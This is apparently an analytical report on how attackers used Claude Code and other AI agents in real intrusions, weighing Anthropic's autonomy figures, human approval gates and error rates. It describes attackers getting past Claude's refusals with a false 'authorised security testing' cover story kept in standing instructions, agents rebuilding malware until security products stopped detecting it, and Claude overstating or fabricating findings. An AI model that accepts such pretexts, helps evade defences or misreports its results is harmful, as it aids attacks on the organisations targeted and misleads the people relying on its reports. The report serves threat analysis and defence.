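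Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-linked group, GTG-20006, that broke into hotel Wi-Fi vendors and used AI throughout its operations. Anthropic identifies the hotel activity as the same activity Microsoft had reported, and details in the two accounts are consistent. Anthropic lists Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft describes malware that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and a control panel named "CloudSync Console". Both companies also report malware that stops the victim's security software from updating.

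Microsoft's account, which draws on its study of malware and network traffic, shows that Anthropic's reporting can match the evidence an intrusion leaves behind. The account is not fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Microsoft does not explain how it knows the extent of the AI use, except to say that the style of one script suggests AI-assisted coding. Some of that knowledge may have come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

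Evidence found by the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io depends less on any developer. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the company's researchers followed known attack infrastructure to servers in Hong Kong whose operators had left their files open to anyone. One directory held 2,431 files, including victims' source code, attack scripts and logs of the operators' AI sessions, with notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into Thai and Afghan government systems and two Taiwanese companies. Hunt.io suspected they were Chinese but did not name a group. It published addresses, file fingerprints and the exact version of Claude Code. Hunt.io has a commercial interest of its own, because it sells the search tool it used, but others can check much of what it published.

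According to Hunt.io, Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. This partly supports Saade's doubt about a Chinese group relying on an American model, although these operators still chose an American tool. If they sent their requests to DeepSeek's model, Anthropic may have seen little of the campaign, even though its software was running it.

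The Microsoft and Hunt.io reports and The DFIR Report's discovery support the general pattern Anthropic described in 2025, in which hackers use AI agents to carry out parts of real intrusions. They do not verify Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because none of them examined its victims, servers or Claude accounts, and most of the activity they describe took place in 2026, when attackers had newer models and tools. Direct confirmation would have to come from a victim's account of a break-in, or from one of the organisations that received Anthropic's indicators privately.

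## Autonomy: what "80 to 90 percent" measures

In at least four statements, Anthropic put Claude's share of the GTG-1002 campaign at 80 to 90 percent, but it measured something different each time. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude had carried out that much of "all tactical work", and in its summary for general readers it applied the figure to the whole campaign. Anthropic's Logan Graham used the figure twice more at the congressional hearing on 17 December 2025, whose record the House Committee on Homeland Security has published. He told members that the attackers had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do", and in his written statement he applied the figure to the campaign's tasks.

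These four totals differ. Choosing targets, for example, is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work. Scanning a network is tactical, but software has long done most of it, so it hardly counts as work that previously required humans. Anthropic's use of one range for all four suggests that the range is a rough estimate, not a measurement.

The estimate of the human share is similarly unclear. Anthropic put it at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". This and Claude's 80 to 90 percent add up to 100 percent only if total effort means the same thing as tactical work. In that case, people must have done some of the hands-on hacking themselves. In his written statement, however, Graham described the remaining 10 to 20 percent as tasks in which operators directed Claude and reviewed its output. If he is right, Claude did nearly all the tactical work, and the 80 to 90 percent is its share of a larger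 total that includes supervision.

### Time, effort, tasks and decisions

Working time is the easiest total to check, because Anthropic published timings for two sequences. In the exploitation example, the operator took two to ten minutes and Claude took one to four hours, so the human share of working time was between 0.8 percent (2 minutes out of 242) and 14 percent (10 out of 70). In the database example, the operator took 5 to 20 minutes and Claude took two to six hours, so the human share was between 1.4 percent (5 minutes out of 365) and 14 percent (20 out of 140).

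The human share of the time was about 1 to 14 percent in each example. The low end pairs the quickest review with the longest run, and the high end pairs the slowest review with the shortest run. If longer runs also took longer to review, the human share was between about 3 and 5 percent in both cases, well below Anthropic's 10 to 20 percent.

Both figures may be right, because the two examples leave out entering the target, preparing the cover story for Claude and the whole credential phase. Suppose Claude spent ten hours on each of thirty targets (300 hours) and operators spent half an hour reviewing each one (15 hours). The human share would be just under 5 percent. Another 38 hours of human work, about one person's working week, would raise it to 15 percent, the middle of Anthropic's range. Checking Claude's claims by hand could easily have taken that long.

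Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the entire system and "human intensive". If it had taken one programmer four 40-hour weeks, counting that time would raise the human share in the same invented campaign to 37 percent. Anthropic's range therefore probably leaves out most of the programming, unless it was quick or Claude ran for far more than 300 hours.

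Effort also differs from time because Claude and a person do different amounts of work in an hour. Anthropic says Claude did its reconnaissance in a fraction of the time a human team would have needed. If three hours of Claude's work replaced thirty hours of skilled labour, a ten-minute review was about half of 1 percent of the total, measured in human hours. Anthropic has not said whether it counted Claude's hours or the human hours they replaced. It inferred the shares from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, which all measure Claude's activity. An operator who spent an afternoon reading Claude's notes with no session open would barely have affected these measures.

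Counting tasks gives the result closest to Anthropic's figure. In the exploitation example, Anthropic lists fourteen actions by Claude and two by the operator, so the human share is 12.5 percent. In the database example it lists nine and two, so the human share is 18 percent. Both fall within the 10 to 20 percent range, and Graham refers to tasks in his written statement. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't say it counted this way. The count also depends on how tasks are divided, since "scans target infrastructure" could be one item or fifty, and it gives approving a break-in the same weight as writing a summary.

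The campaign involved thousands of requests, so people account for a tiny share of the individual actions. If Claude made a thousand requests against one target and people stepped in five times, the human share would be about half of 1 percent. People account for all of the critical decisions, which Anthropic estimated at four to six per target, but this is partly because the estimate covers only points where people intervened. It leaves out choices Claude made alone, such as creating a backdoor account.

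| What is counted | Human share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Individual actions | Under 1 percent | Five interventions against an assumed thousand requests |
| Working time | 1 to 14 percent | Anthropic's two timed examples |
| Listed tasks | 12.5 and 18 percent | The actions listed in the same two examples |
| Total effort | 10 to 20 percent | Anthropic's estimate |
| Critical decisions | All | Anthropic's count of the points where people intervened |

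Graham's estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager may be the same judgement as the 80 to 90 percent figure rather than separate support for it. Ten workers out of eleven people is 91 percent, and Graham offered the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of what he meant by the team. Klein had also told CyberScoop in November that the work would have taken about ten people.

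Some members of Congress took the figures further than Graham had. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said in his opening statement that complex attacks could now proceed "with little-to-no human intervention". Representative Morgan Luttrell spoke of AI reducing hundreds of attackers to two or three, whereas Graham had estimated a reduction from ten workers and a manager to just the manager. Graham, however, wrote in his statement that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points.

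### Automation and autonomy

All these percentages measure automation, the share of a process that runs without a person carrying out the steps. Autonomy is how much a system chooses the steps itself, based on what it finds. A script that tries one known flaw against a million addresses is completely automated but has almost no autonomy, because its programmer made every choice beforehand. A model that decides which of forty stolen passwords to try on which server has some autonomy, even if it must wait for permission to log in.

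Claude could therefore have done 90 percent of the work with a lot of autonomy or very little. A useful description of its autonomy has to include which choices it made, how long it worked between human decisions and what limits people had set. In the database example, Claude chose which tables to query, which accounts mattered and how to rank the results. All nine of its listed actions came before the operator's only review, so it worked for two to six hours without review. Its limits were the database and the stolen credentials it started with. In the exploitation example, the operator reviewed the exploit after Claude tested it and before Claude used it, so Claude's longest stretch alone was shorter than the one to four hours it worked in total. The stored notes that let an operation resume days later do not show that Claude worked for days without a human decision.

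Programmers may also have built some of the decisions into ordinary code. Claude broke the attacks into tasks, but the framework's logic managed the move from one phase to the next. If the programmers fixed the order as scan, test, report and wait for approval, the software repeated their decision for every target. Without seeing the framework's code, outsiders can't tell how much of the campaign's structure came from Claude and how much from the framework's programmers.

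Experts who disagreed about the campaign's autonomy were often describing different parts of it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid, closer to "advanced automation than true autonomy". She emphasized the decisions people supervised and the errors they had to correct. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had done most of the orchestration. Klein took a position between the two, calling it the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen but "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

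### What older tools could already do

Several critics argued that even the automation was not new. Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf, and Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that state-backed groups had used automation for years. Mitrokotsa said existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. A vulnerability scanner sends standard probes to a machine and compares the replies with a list of known flaws. An exploit kit identifies the software a victim is running and picks a matching attack from a stored set. Either can cover far more than thirty organisations without a person operating it.

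This objection matters most for Graham's spoken version of the figure, which referred to work that had previously required humans. Suppose an intrusion consists of 100 equal tasks, Claude does 85 of them, and ordinary tools could already have done 50 of those 85. Then only 50 tasks had needed people, and Claude has taken over 35 of them, or 70 percent. If ordinary tools could have done 75, Claude has taken over 10 of the remaining 25, or 40 percent. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

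Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude had been so useful. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes his remarks to Ars Technica. He refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why these attackers would get what they wanted from the models 90 percent of the time when other users had a different experience.

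Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the success rate that Tentler's question assumes. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and a model can do nine-tenths of the work while doing much of it badly. That can be good enough for an attacker, who can discard twenty-five failures and keep five successes. Royal Hansen of Google repeated an old security adage at the December hearing, that an attacker needs to be right once and a defender all the time. A defender using the same model could reasonably find it much less helpful.

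Others also got such results from AI in 2025. CyberScoop noted that an AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped leaderboards on platforms that pay researchers for finding flaws, and that New York University researchers had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to build a framework similar to the attackers', which automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Graham told Congress that in Anthropic's tests, models had gone from failing most basic security tasks to beating humans in some competitions within two years, though he was describing his own company's work. These examples make Anthropic's claim about Claude's performance less surprising than Tentler suggested, though they don't prove it.

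The stronger reply to the critics is that Claude, by Anthropic's account, decided how to use the standard tools' results. A scanner can find an open service and a password cracker can recover a password, but a person ordinarily has to see that the password might open the service. Scripts can branch, but only in ways their programmer anticipated. Anthropic says Claude read the results, wrote an exploit for the flaw it had found, and worked out which credentials opened which systems. Doing this on a network that nobody had described to it in advance requires choosing the next step, which older tools left to people.

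Sorting the stolen data is the other clear difference. A conventional program can search files for "confidential" or a product's name, but it will miss a valuable design document that contains neither. Claude could read the documents and judge their content. Analysts previously had to do that work, so it belongs in Graham's total however one counts the scanning.

The evidence for this reply is thin. Anthropic's exploitation example goes from scan to exploit in textbook order, with no dead end or change of plan, so it doesn't show how well Claude coped with the unexpected. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the operators agreed with Claude's ranking of the stolen data. Easterly listed the information that would settle the matter, including prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to intervene. The published account supports the claim that Claude made choices older tools could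 not, but it doesn't give enough detail to judge how good those choices were.

### From advice to execution

Klein described how attackers' use of AI progressed during 2025. In March, they were copying text between a chatbot and their own tools as they tried to build malware or phishing messages. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to produce scripts faster. In September, GTG-1002 had it carry out intrusions. Other cases from that year show why the amount of AI assistance is a poor guide to how far along this progression a campaign was.

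Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a case at the advice end, in which a Chinese group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The group used Claude to write tools for scanning Vietnamese addresses, improve its password attacks, adapt exploits to gain higher privileges and plan its movement through networks. It appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 broad tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, or 86 percent, which happens to fall within the range Anthropic later gave for GTG-1002. But Anthropic describes Claude's role as adviser, programmer and analyst. On the published evidence, the group's members still directed each step of the operation and carried it out. A campaign can therefore use AI at nearly every stage while giving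 it hardly any autonomy.

The OpenAI and Volexity reports of October 2025 belong near the same end, although the pace of the campaigns Volexity studied suggests they may have been more automated. Neither company described a model moving through a victim's network.

Dependence on AI is different from autonomy. Anthropic also reported that North Korean workers had obtained remote programming jobs under false identities, to earn money for the regime, and seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation without Claude. In another case, a British criminal sold ransomware that he apparently could not have built himself for $400 to $1,200. These people could have done very little without Claude, so by one measure its contribution was close to 100 percent. Yet while Claude supplied the skill, they had to ask for each piece of help, sometimes for things as basic as the meaning of an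 emoticon.

The extortion case that Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 is much closer to GTG-1002. One criminal used Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Like GTG-1002, the criminal ran Claude Code on Kali Linux and claimed to be doing authorised security testing. A file of standing instructions, which Claude Code read at every session, contained this cover story and the criminal's preferred methods. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, helped to harvest credentials during live intrusions and copied out sensitive data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

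Anthropic's two descriptions of GTG-2002 are hard to reconcile. In August it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. In November, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, the company wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. These statements can both be true if the criminal kept in close touch with Claude but let it settle important questions. GTG-1002's operators intervened less often and kept the important decisions for themselves. GTG-1002 was therefore more autonomous in how rarely people intervened, though GTG-2002 may have been more autonomous in the importance of the decisions left to Claude.

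Anthropic's account of the extortion case also includes an example of adaptation that is missing from its GTG-1002 account. Claude had disguised a tool to get it past Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. When the first attempts failed, Claude suggested other methods, such as encrypting text inside the tool and giving the tool the name of a legitimate Microsoft program. The adaptation would be considerably more autonomous if Claude noticed the failures itself than if the criminal reported them, but Anthropic doesn't say which happened.

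The number of victims is a poor basis for comparing the two. The criminal chose targets from whatever his scans found exposed and could move on from any that proved difficult, whereas GTG-1002's operators began with particular organisations. A tool needs less skill and less help to break into the easiest of several thousand targets than to break into a particular chemical manufacturer.

### The 832 banned accounts

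The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues gives some idea of how unusual GTG-1002 was. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysts chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample does not represent all misuse. They extracted the techniques from a written summary of each account's activity, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

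Most of the activity was preparation. About 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, and fewer than a dozen used it for the remote-login services that intruders often use to move between machines. Some attackers may never have got far enough into a network to need help with lateral movement, and others may have done it themselves. The campaign in which Claude itself moved through victims' networks was far from typical.

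Most attackers who had an agentic tool did not use it to move through a network. About 80 percent of the accounts, or hundreds of attackers, used Claude Code, which can run commands and choose its next step, but at most 54 used it this way. Anthropic gave similar risk scores to attackers who used Claude through a chat window and those who used Claude Code. Attackers moved somewhat towards live operations during the year. In the second half, Guru and colleagues saw more searching for accounts inside victims' systems, more automated data theft and less tool development. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

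Across the sample, the number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly related to risk, which fits the analysts' view that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration rather than its 30 techniques. Comparing that total with the median of 16 needs some care, because the study counts techniques per account and GTG-1002 used many accounts. If the 30 techniques are a combined total, a single GTG-1002 account may have been closer to the median.

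Anthropic devised the risk score and applied it to its own data, and the score's design affects more than GTG-1002's rating. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and the analysts call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But they also say it is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily. When they removed their rating of attackers' technical skill to check whether it was driving the results, the ranking barely changed. That test does not show how much the results depend on the component for the model's contribution, which favoured GTG-1002.

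The conclusion about orchestration rests on the analysts' reading of one case, which is a different weakness. ATT&CK has categories for stealing a password or copying a file but none for an AI that decides to do one after the other. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add some. Until it does, a count of ATT&CK techniques cannot show how many of the other banned accounts were also using AI to orchestrate attacks on a smaller scale.

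## Human supervision: which decisions stayed with people

Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort in the GTG-1002 campaign. That effort included jobs as different as choosing which government agency to attack, which takes political judgement, and trying a password, which takes a few seconds. A single percentage doesn't show which of these jobs software could take over, so it helps to sort them by function. Supervision here means anything a person does to direct, permit or correct the AI's work.

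### Four kinds of supervision

Setting goals means deciding what the operation is for, including which organisations to attack and what information to look for. In the invented case of the chemical manufacturer, an official chooses the company and asks for the catalyst process.

Approving escalation means permitting the software to take a more consequential step. For example, the software finds a maintenance password, works out which server it might open, and waits for permission to try it. The operator grants that permission without contributing any technical skill.

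Checking the AI's results means finding out whether they are true, for example by trying a password it reported. If nobody checks, the operation continues, possibly with false information.

Rescuing a stalled operation means stepping in when the AI can't continue by itself. For example, if a supplier portal blocks the attackers' address and Claude keeps sending the same request for an hour, the attack ends there unless an operator notices and changes the approach.

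One act can serve several functions. An operator who reads a list of stolen passwords, crosses out two that look wrong and lets Claude use the rest has both checked the list and approved its use. Separating these functions still matters for judging whether AI could replace the operators, because an AI working without staff could skip the approvals but would have to do the checking and rescuing itself.

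### What people did in GTG-1002

| What people did | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|
| Chose the organisations and entered them into the framework | Setting goals |
| Directed Claude to search a technology company's systems for proprietary information | Setting goals |
| Read the reconnaissance summary and allowed exploitation | Checking results, approving escalation |
| Authorised the use of stolen credentials and entry to sensitive systems | Approving escalation |
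| Tested credentials and discoveries that Claude claimed | Checking results |
| Questioned output that looked wrong | Checking results, possibly rescue |
| Settled which data to take and keep | Approving escalation, setting goals |
| Passed access to other teams | Setting goals |

The human operators mostly chose which organisations to attack. Once inside a victim's network, Claude often chose which machines to attack next, based on what it had already found. Anthropic describes this as "self-directed targeting".

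The operators' instructions during an attack could be very short. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites a Wall Street Journal report that people only had to step in occasionally. They might type just "yes, continue", or tell Claude that something looked wrong and ask if it was sure. Typing "yes, continue" approves the next step without checking whether Claude's findings are correct. Asking Claude if it is sure is a weak check, because the answer comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. To know that a credential was real, the operators needed evidence from outside the model, such as a successful login.

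None of the published accounts describes a clear case of rescue. CyberScoop wrote that people sometimes sent Claude back to work and had to make sure the backend systems were running, which would count as rescue if the operation had stopped, but it gave no example. This gap is serious because most of the attempted intrusions failed. The few successes show what Claude could do without that kind of help only if the operators dropped every attack that stalled. If they restarted one and it succeeded, that success depended on a person's skill.

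### Supervision before the campaign

Much of the supervision may have happened before Claude scanned its first target. According to CyberScoop, the framework needed significant backend development to make sure Claude followed every step correctly, and connecting Claude to its scanning tools took coding expertise and planning.

With this kind of programming, people can do some of the supervising in advance. One rule can keep an attack going with nobody present by switching to another address when the target blocks the current one, and another can check results by trying each password before recording it as valid. The programmers probably built in the approval gates too, since Claude wrote up its findings for review once it had enough evidence to attempt exploitation. If people rarely had to step in during an attack, that may be because Claude was capable, or because programmers had already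 solved the same problems in trial runs.

The cover story of legitimate security testing was also part of the preparation, although it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Without it, Claude might have refused, which would have stalled the attack at the start. That obstacle came from Claude's training to avoid harm, not from a lack of hacking skill, so a group using a model without such training could have skipped the cover story.

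### How long the approvals could have taken

If a campaign means the attack on one target, Anthropic's estimate of four to six critical decisions per campaign gives 120 to 180 decisions for thirty targets. The full report supports that reading, because Anthropic writes there that operators began campaigns by entering a target and that Claude kept a separate working context for each active campaign. In the two timed examples, the human part took between 2 and 20 minutes. The total is then:

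- at least 120 decisions × 2 minutes = 240 minutes, or 4 hours
- at most 180 decisions × 20 minutes = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours

Sixty hours is an upper limit, reached only if every attack required every decision and every decision took as long as the slowest review. Most attacks failed, and an attack that never gets in requires no decisions about stolen passwords or data. If five of the thirty attacks required all six decisions and the other 25 ended after two, the choice of target and the approval of exploitation, there would be 80 decisions, taking about 27 hours at 20 minutes each. Many would take less than 20 minutes, since approving exploitation took at most ten in Anthropic's example.

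The sum is an upper limit only if Anthropic's figures are right. Both timed examples describe successful attacks, and an operator who had to consult a superior about a sensitive target could have taken much longer than 20 minutes. The sum also covers only approvals, so it excludes building the framework, researching targets, any checks outside the timed reviews, repairing whatever broke, and the work of the teams that took over access afterwards.

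Even 60 hours would fit into one person's working time. Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the campaign, and a person working eight hours a day, five days a week, works 80 hours in two weeks. The approvals are therefore consistent with Graham's description of a single human manager, but they don't show that GTG-1002 had only one.

The approvals may have slowed the group more by making Claude wait than by taking up the operators' time. Klein told CyberScoop that the usage logs showed activity mostly from 9am to 6pm, with none at weekends. A report that Claude finished just after six on a Friday would have gone unanswered for 63 hours, several times as long as the work took in either of Anthropic's timed examples. The group seems to have made little use of Claude's ability to work through the night, either because Claude ran out of approved tasks or because the operators shut the framework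 down when they went home. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic described in September 2026, kept its vulnerability research and data collection running while its members were away.

### Were the gates needed or chosen?

A needed gate reduces the AI's failures, such as attacking the wrong machine or relying on an invented password. A chosen gate exists because the people in charge want to make the decision themselves, even though the AI would do equally well without them. State units work under a chain of command, and a discovered break-in can damage relations with another country or expose other operations that use the same servers. Officials may not want software to decide when to take that risk.

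State hackers hold back in this way even without AI. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes how Forest Blizzard, another state group, redirected internet traffic through servers it controlled. This let the group try to intercept the contents of victims' connections, but it did not always do so. Microsoft thinks the group probably chose to reserve interception for targets of intelligence priority.

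For GTG-1002, the evidence is ambiguous about whether Claude needed human supervision. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham listed the need for a human operator among the campaign's "critical limitations", which suggests that Claude could not have managed alone. But he explained the limitation by saying that the models "still requested approval" before exploitation, before using stolen credentials and before the final decisions on exfiltration. This shows that Claude paused for approval, but it doesn't show that Claude would have gone wrong without it. The operators may have instructed Claude to ask, and some requests may even have come from Claude Code's default permission settings.

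The placement of the approval points suggests that the operators chose them. Writing a working exploit was probably among the hardest technical tasks in Anthropic's example, and Claude did it without review. People stepped in before the operation broke into a network, used stolen passwords, opened a particularly sensitive system or took data, all steps that make discovery more serious. But Claude also tested an exploit on a live system and created a backdoor account without approval, and a unit mainly worried about discovery would have wanted to approve both.

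Operators seem to have needed to check Claude's findings, however long it took, because someone had to catch its false claims. Anthropic calls these claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Operators reviewed findings and gave approval in the same session, so they may have had to stop for the review even if requiring approval was a choice.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same attacks in a laboratory with and without a person at the approval gates. If automatic approval left the success rate unchanged, the gates were not needed for the attacks to succeed. The operators' own records would also help. If most refusals concerned exploits that didn't work or credentials that Claude had made up, the operators were catching errors, whereas if most concerned sound plans against politically awkward targets, they were managing risk. Anthropic has not said how often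 the operators refused a request or why.

An approval gate counts as a limit on the AI's capability only if the operation needed it. If people chose to add the gate because of a risk, they can remove it when they stop worrying about that risk, and the operation will run faster. In a takeover scenario such as Dean's, the AI would have no superior to ask, but it would still have to judge whether each step was worth the risk of discovery. GTG-1002 provides little evidence of how well an AI would do that, because people made most of those judgements.

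Criminals and activists have less reason to worry about diplomacy, so their operations offer a rough comparison. In one of the cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, set agents to find flaws in live web applications and exploit them without human supervision, whereas GTG-1002 stopped for approval before exploiting the flaws it found.

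These cases suggest that by 2026 some attackers could exploit targets without first getting a person's approval. They are weaker evidence about September 2025, because attackers have had newer models since then. Criminals can also tolerate many failures and move on from difficult victims, while a state unit that wants one ministry's files has less room for error and might still need human approval.

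GTG-10007 varied its supervision within a single operation. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule, without human involvement, to collect publicly accessible material, including from US military and government websites. People were involved mainly in developing the software, using its output and carrying out intrusions. This doesn't show whether people stayed involved in intrusions because of the risk or the difficulty, since breaking into a network is both riskier and harder than downloading public web pages.

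### GTG-20006

In the Russian-linked group GTG-20006, people served more to maintain the system than to approve its actions. Anthropic disrupted the group in the same period as these other cases, and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft dates the group's AI-augmented operations to February 2026, and its account of the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks matches Anthropic's in several details.

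Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

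The group used AI at nearly every stage. AI workflows built lists of people to target, set up phishing infrastructure, sent the messages and watched for victims who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks, moved between machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware. The group had designed them to repeat this until the malware escaped detection.

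Espionage groups have always had to replace tools that defenders learned to recognise, and forcing them to do this work was one way defenders could slow them down. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders can respond. It does not report how long each replacement took to build or how often the replacements worked against real victims.

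People still set the goals, and Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision. It doesn't describe fixed approval gates between phases like those in GTG-1002, but it says Claude carried out parts of the intrusions "under the actor's direction", so the operator may have approved steps along the way. In the malware work, software could do some of the checking, because whether a security product detects a file has a definite answer. Checking whether a stolen document matters is much harder to automate.

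The human operator's main job was to modify "skills", the reusable instructions that drove Claude Code's workflows, when they needed refining. This may have included noticing when a workflow had broken, for example because a phishing target had changed its login page, and rewriting the instructions. Anthropic does not say whether the operator was repairing broken workflows or improving working ones. Frequent repairs would be evidence of a limit on what the AI could do alone, while improvements might show only that the operator wanted better results.

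Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, below operations in which groups of agents attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Parts of the operation were more autonomous than that position suggests. The malware agents worked by themselves, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement. A state-linked group can therefore fully automate much of its routine work and still have a person choose every target.

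### Autonomy and harm

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described increasing AI autonomy but cautioned that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and, in criminal cases, turning what they found into money. People probably select targets by choice, since an intelligence service has little reason to run an operation if it can't decide whom to spy on. Their reason for reviewing results is less clear. They may read stolen files because they want the information, which they would do however good the AI became, or because they don't trust the AI's summary.

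Anthropic also cautioned that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the labour and skill needed for each attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so its main effect is to make less valuable targets worth attacking. Suppose a break-in would cost a criminal $5,000 in labour and earn $3,000. Nobody would attempt it, but if AI cut the cost to $500, thousands of similar victims might become profitable. A target worth millions already justified a skilled person's full attention. Anthropic does not identify the serious compromises, so outsiders can't judge whether close human direction made them worse or whether the attackers gave their best targets more attention.

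## Errors: false findings, failed intrusions and exposure

In an operation like GTG-1002, "error rate" can mean how often the AI makes false claims, how often the attackers fail to get in, or how often they get caught. In the invented attack on the chemical manufacturer, Claude might report a password that doesn't work, find no usable flaw in the supplier portal, or scan the portal so heavily that an administrator notices. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might get into every target, then lose access to them all when an investigator finds its server.

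### False claims in GTG-1002

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" when it worked alone. The company's examples are credentials that did not work and supposedly critical discoveries that turned out to be public information.

A login attempt exposes a bad password within seconds, but an operator needs a search and some knowledge of the subject to recognise that a "secret" document is already on the company's website. If the operator misses this, no technical failure will reveal the mistake, and worthless material may reach the officials who ordered the operation.

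Anthropic published no rate for either mistake, and "frequently" could mean one claim in three or one in twenty. The company does not say how many claims Claude made, what it counted as one claim, or how it learned which were false. A failed login would show up in Claude's session, but if an operator read a stolen file elsewhere and discarded it, the session would contain no record of that. Anthropic may therefore have missed many of the false claims about intelligence value.

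### What checking costs

The rate of false claims determines how much human labour goes into checking them. If a share p of the claims is true and a person needs v minutes to check each one, finding a true claim takes an average of 1/p checks, or v/p minutes.

As an illustration, let each check take five minutes:

- if 80 percent of claims are true, a true finding costs 5 ÷ 0.8, or about 6 minutes
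- if 20 percent are true, it costs 5 ÷ 0.2, or 25 minutes

Getting a hundred true findings would then take about 10 hours of checking in the first case and 42 hours in the second.

The formula assumes that true and false claims take equally long to check. False ones may take longer, because a working exploit confirms the claim, while a failed one may only mean that the checker made a mistake. If a true claim takes 5 minutes to check and a false one takes 15, the checking time per true claim rises to 65 minutes when 20 percent of claims are true, since there are four false claims for each true one.

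Anthropic's timings limit how much the operators can have checked by hand during their reviews. In its exploitation example, the operator spent at most ten minutes on the review, enough for two five-minute checks, and the database example leaves time for four. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all of Claude's results carefully because of its false claims. Either software did most of this validation, or the individual checks were very quick, or the operators did them outside the timed reviews.

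### A controlled trial from 2025

The GTG-1002 disclosure gives no measured error rate, but a trial from the same year does. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professionals on the live computer science networks of a large research university. The Stanford-led team gave the agents and professionals the same target of about 8,000 machines and an account with a student's permissions. It asked each professional to work for at least ten hours and scored the findings by technical difficulty and severity.

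The team also entered its own framework, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of supervising models with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. They also tested existing tools, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex and CyAgent, an agent from earlier research on hacking puzzles.

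| Participant | Rank among 15 | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% |
| Ten professionals together | 1, 3–6, 8–10, 12, 13 | 71 | 97% |

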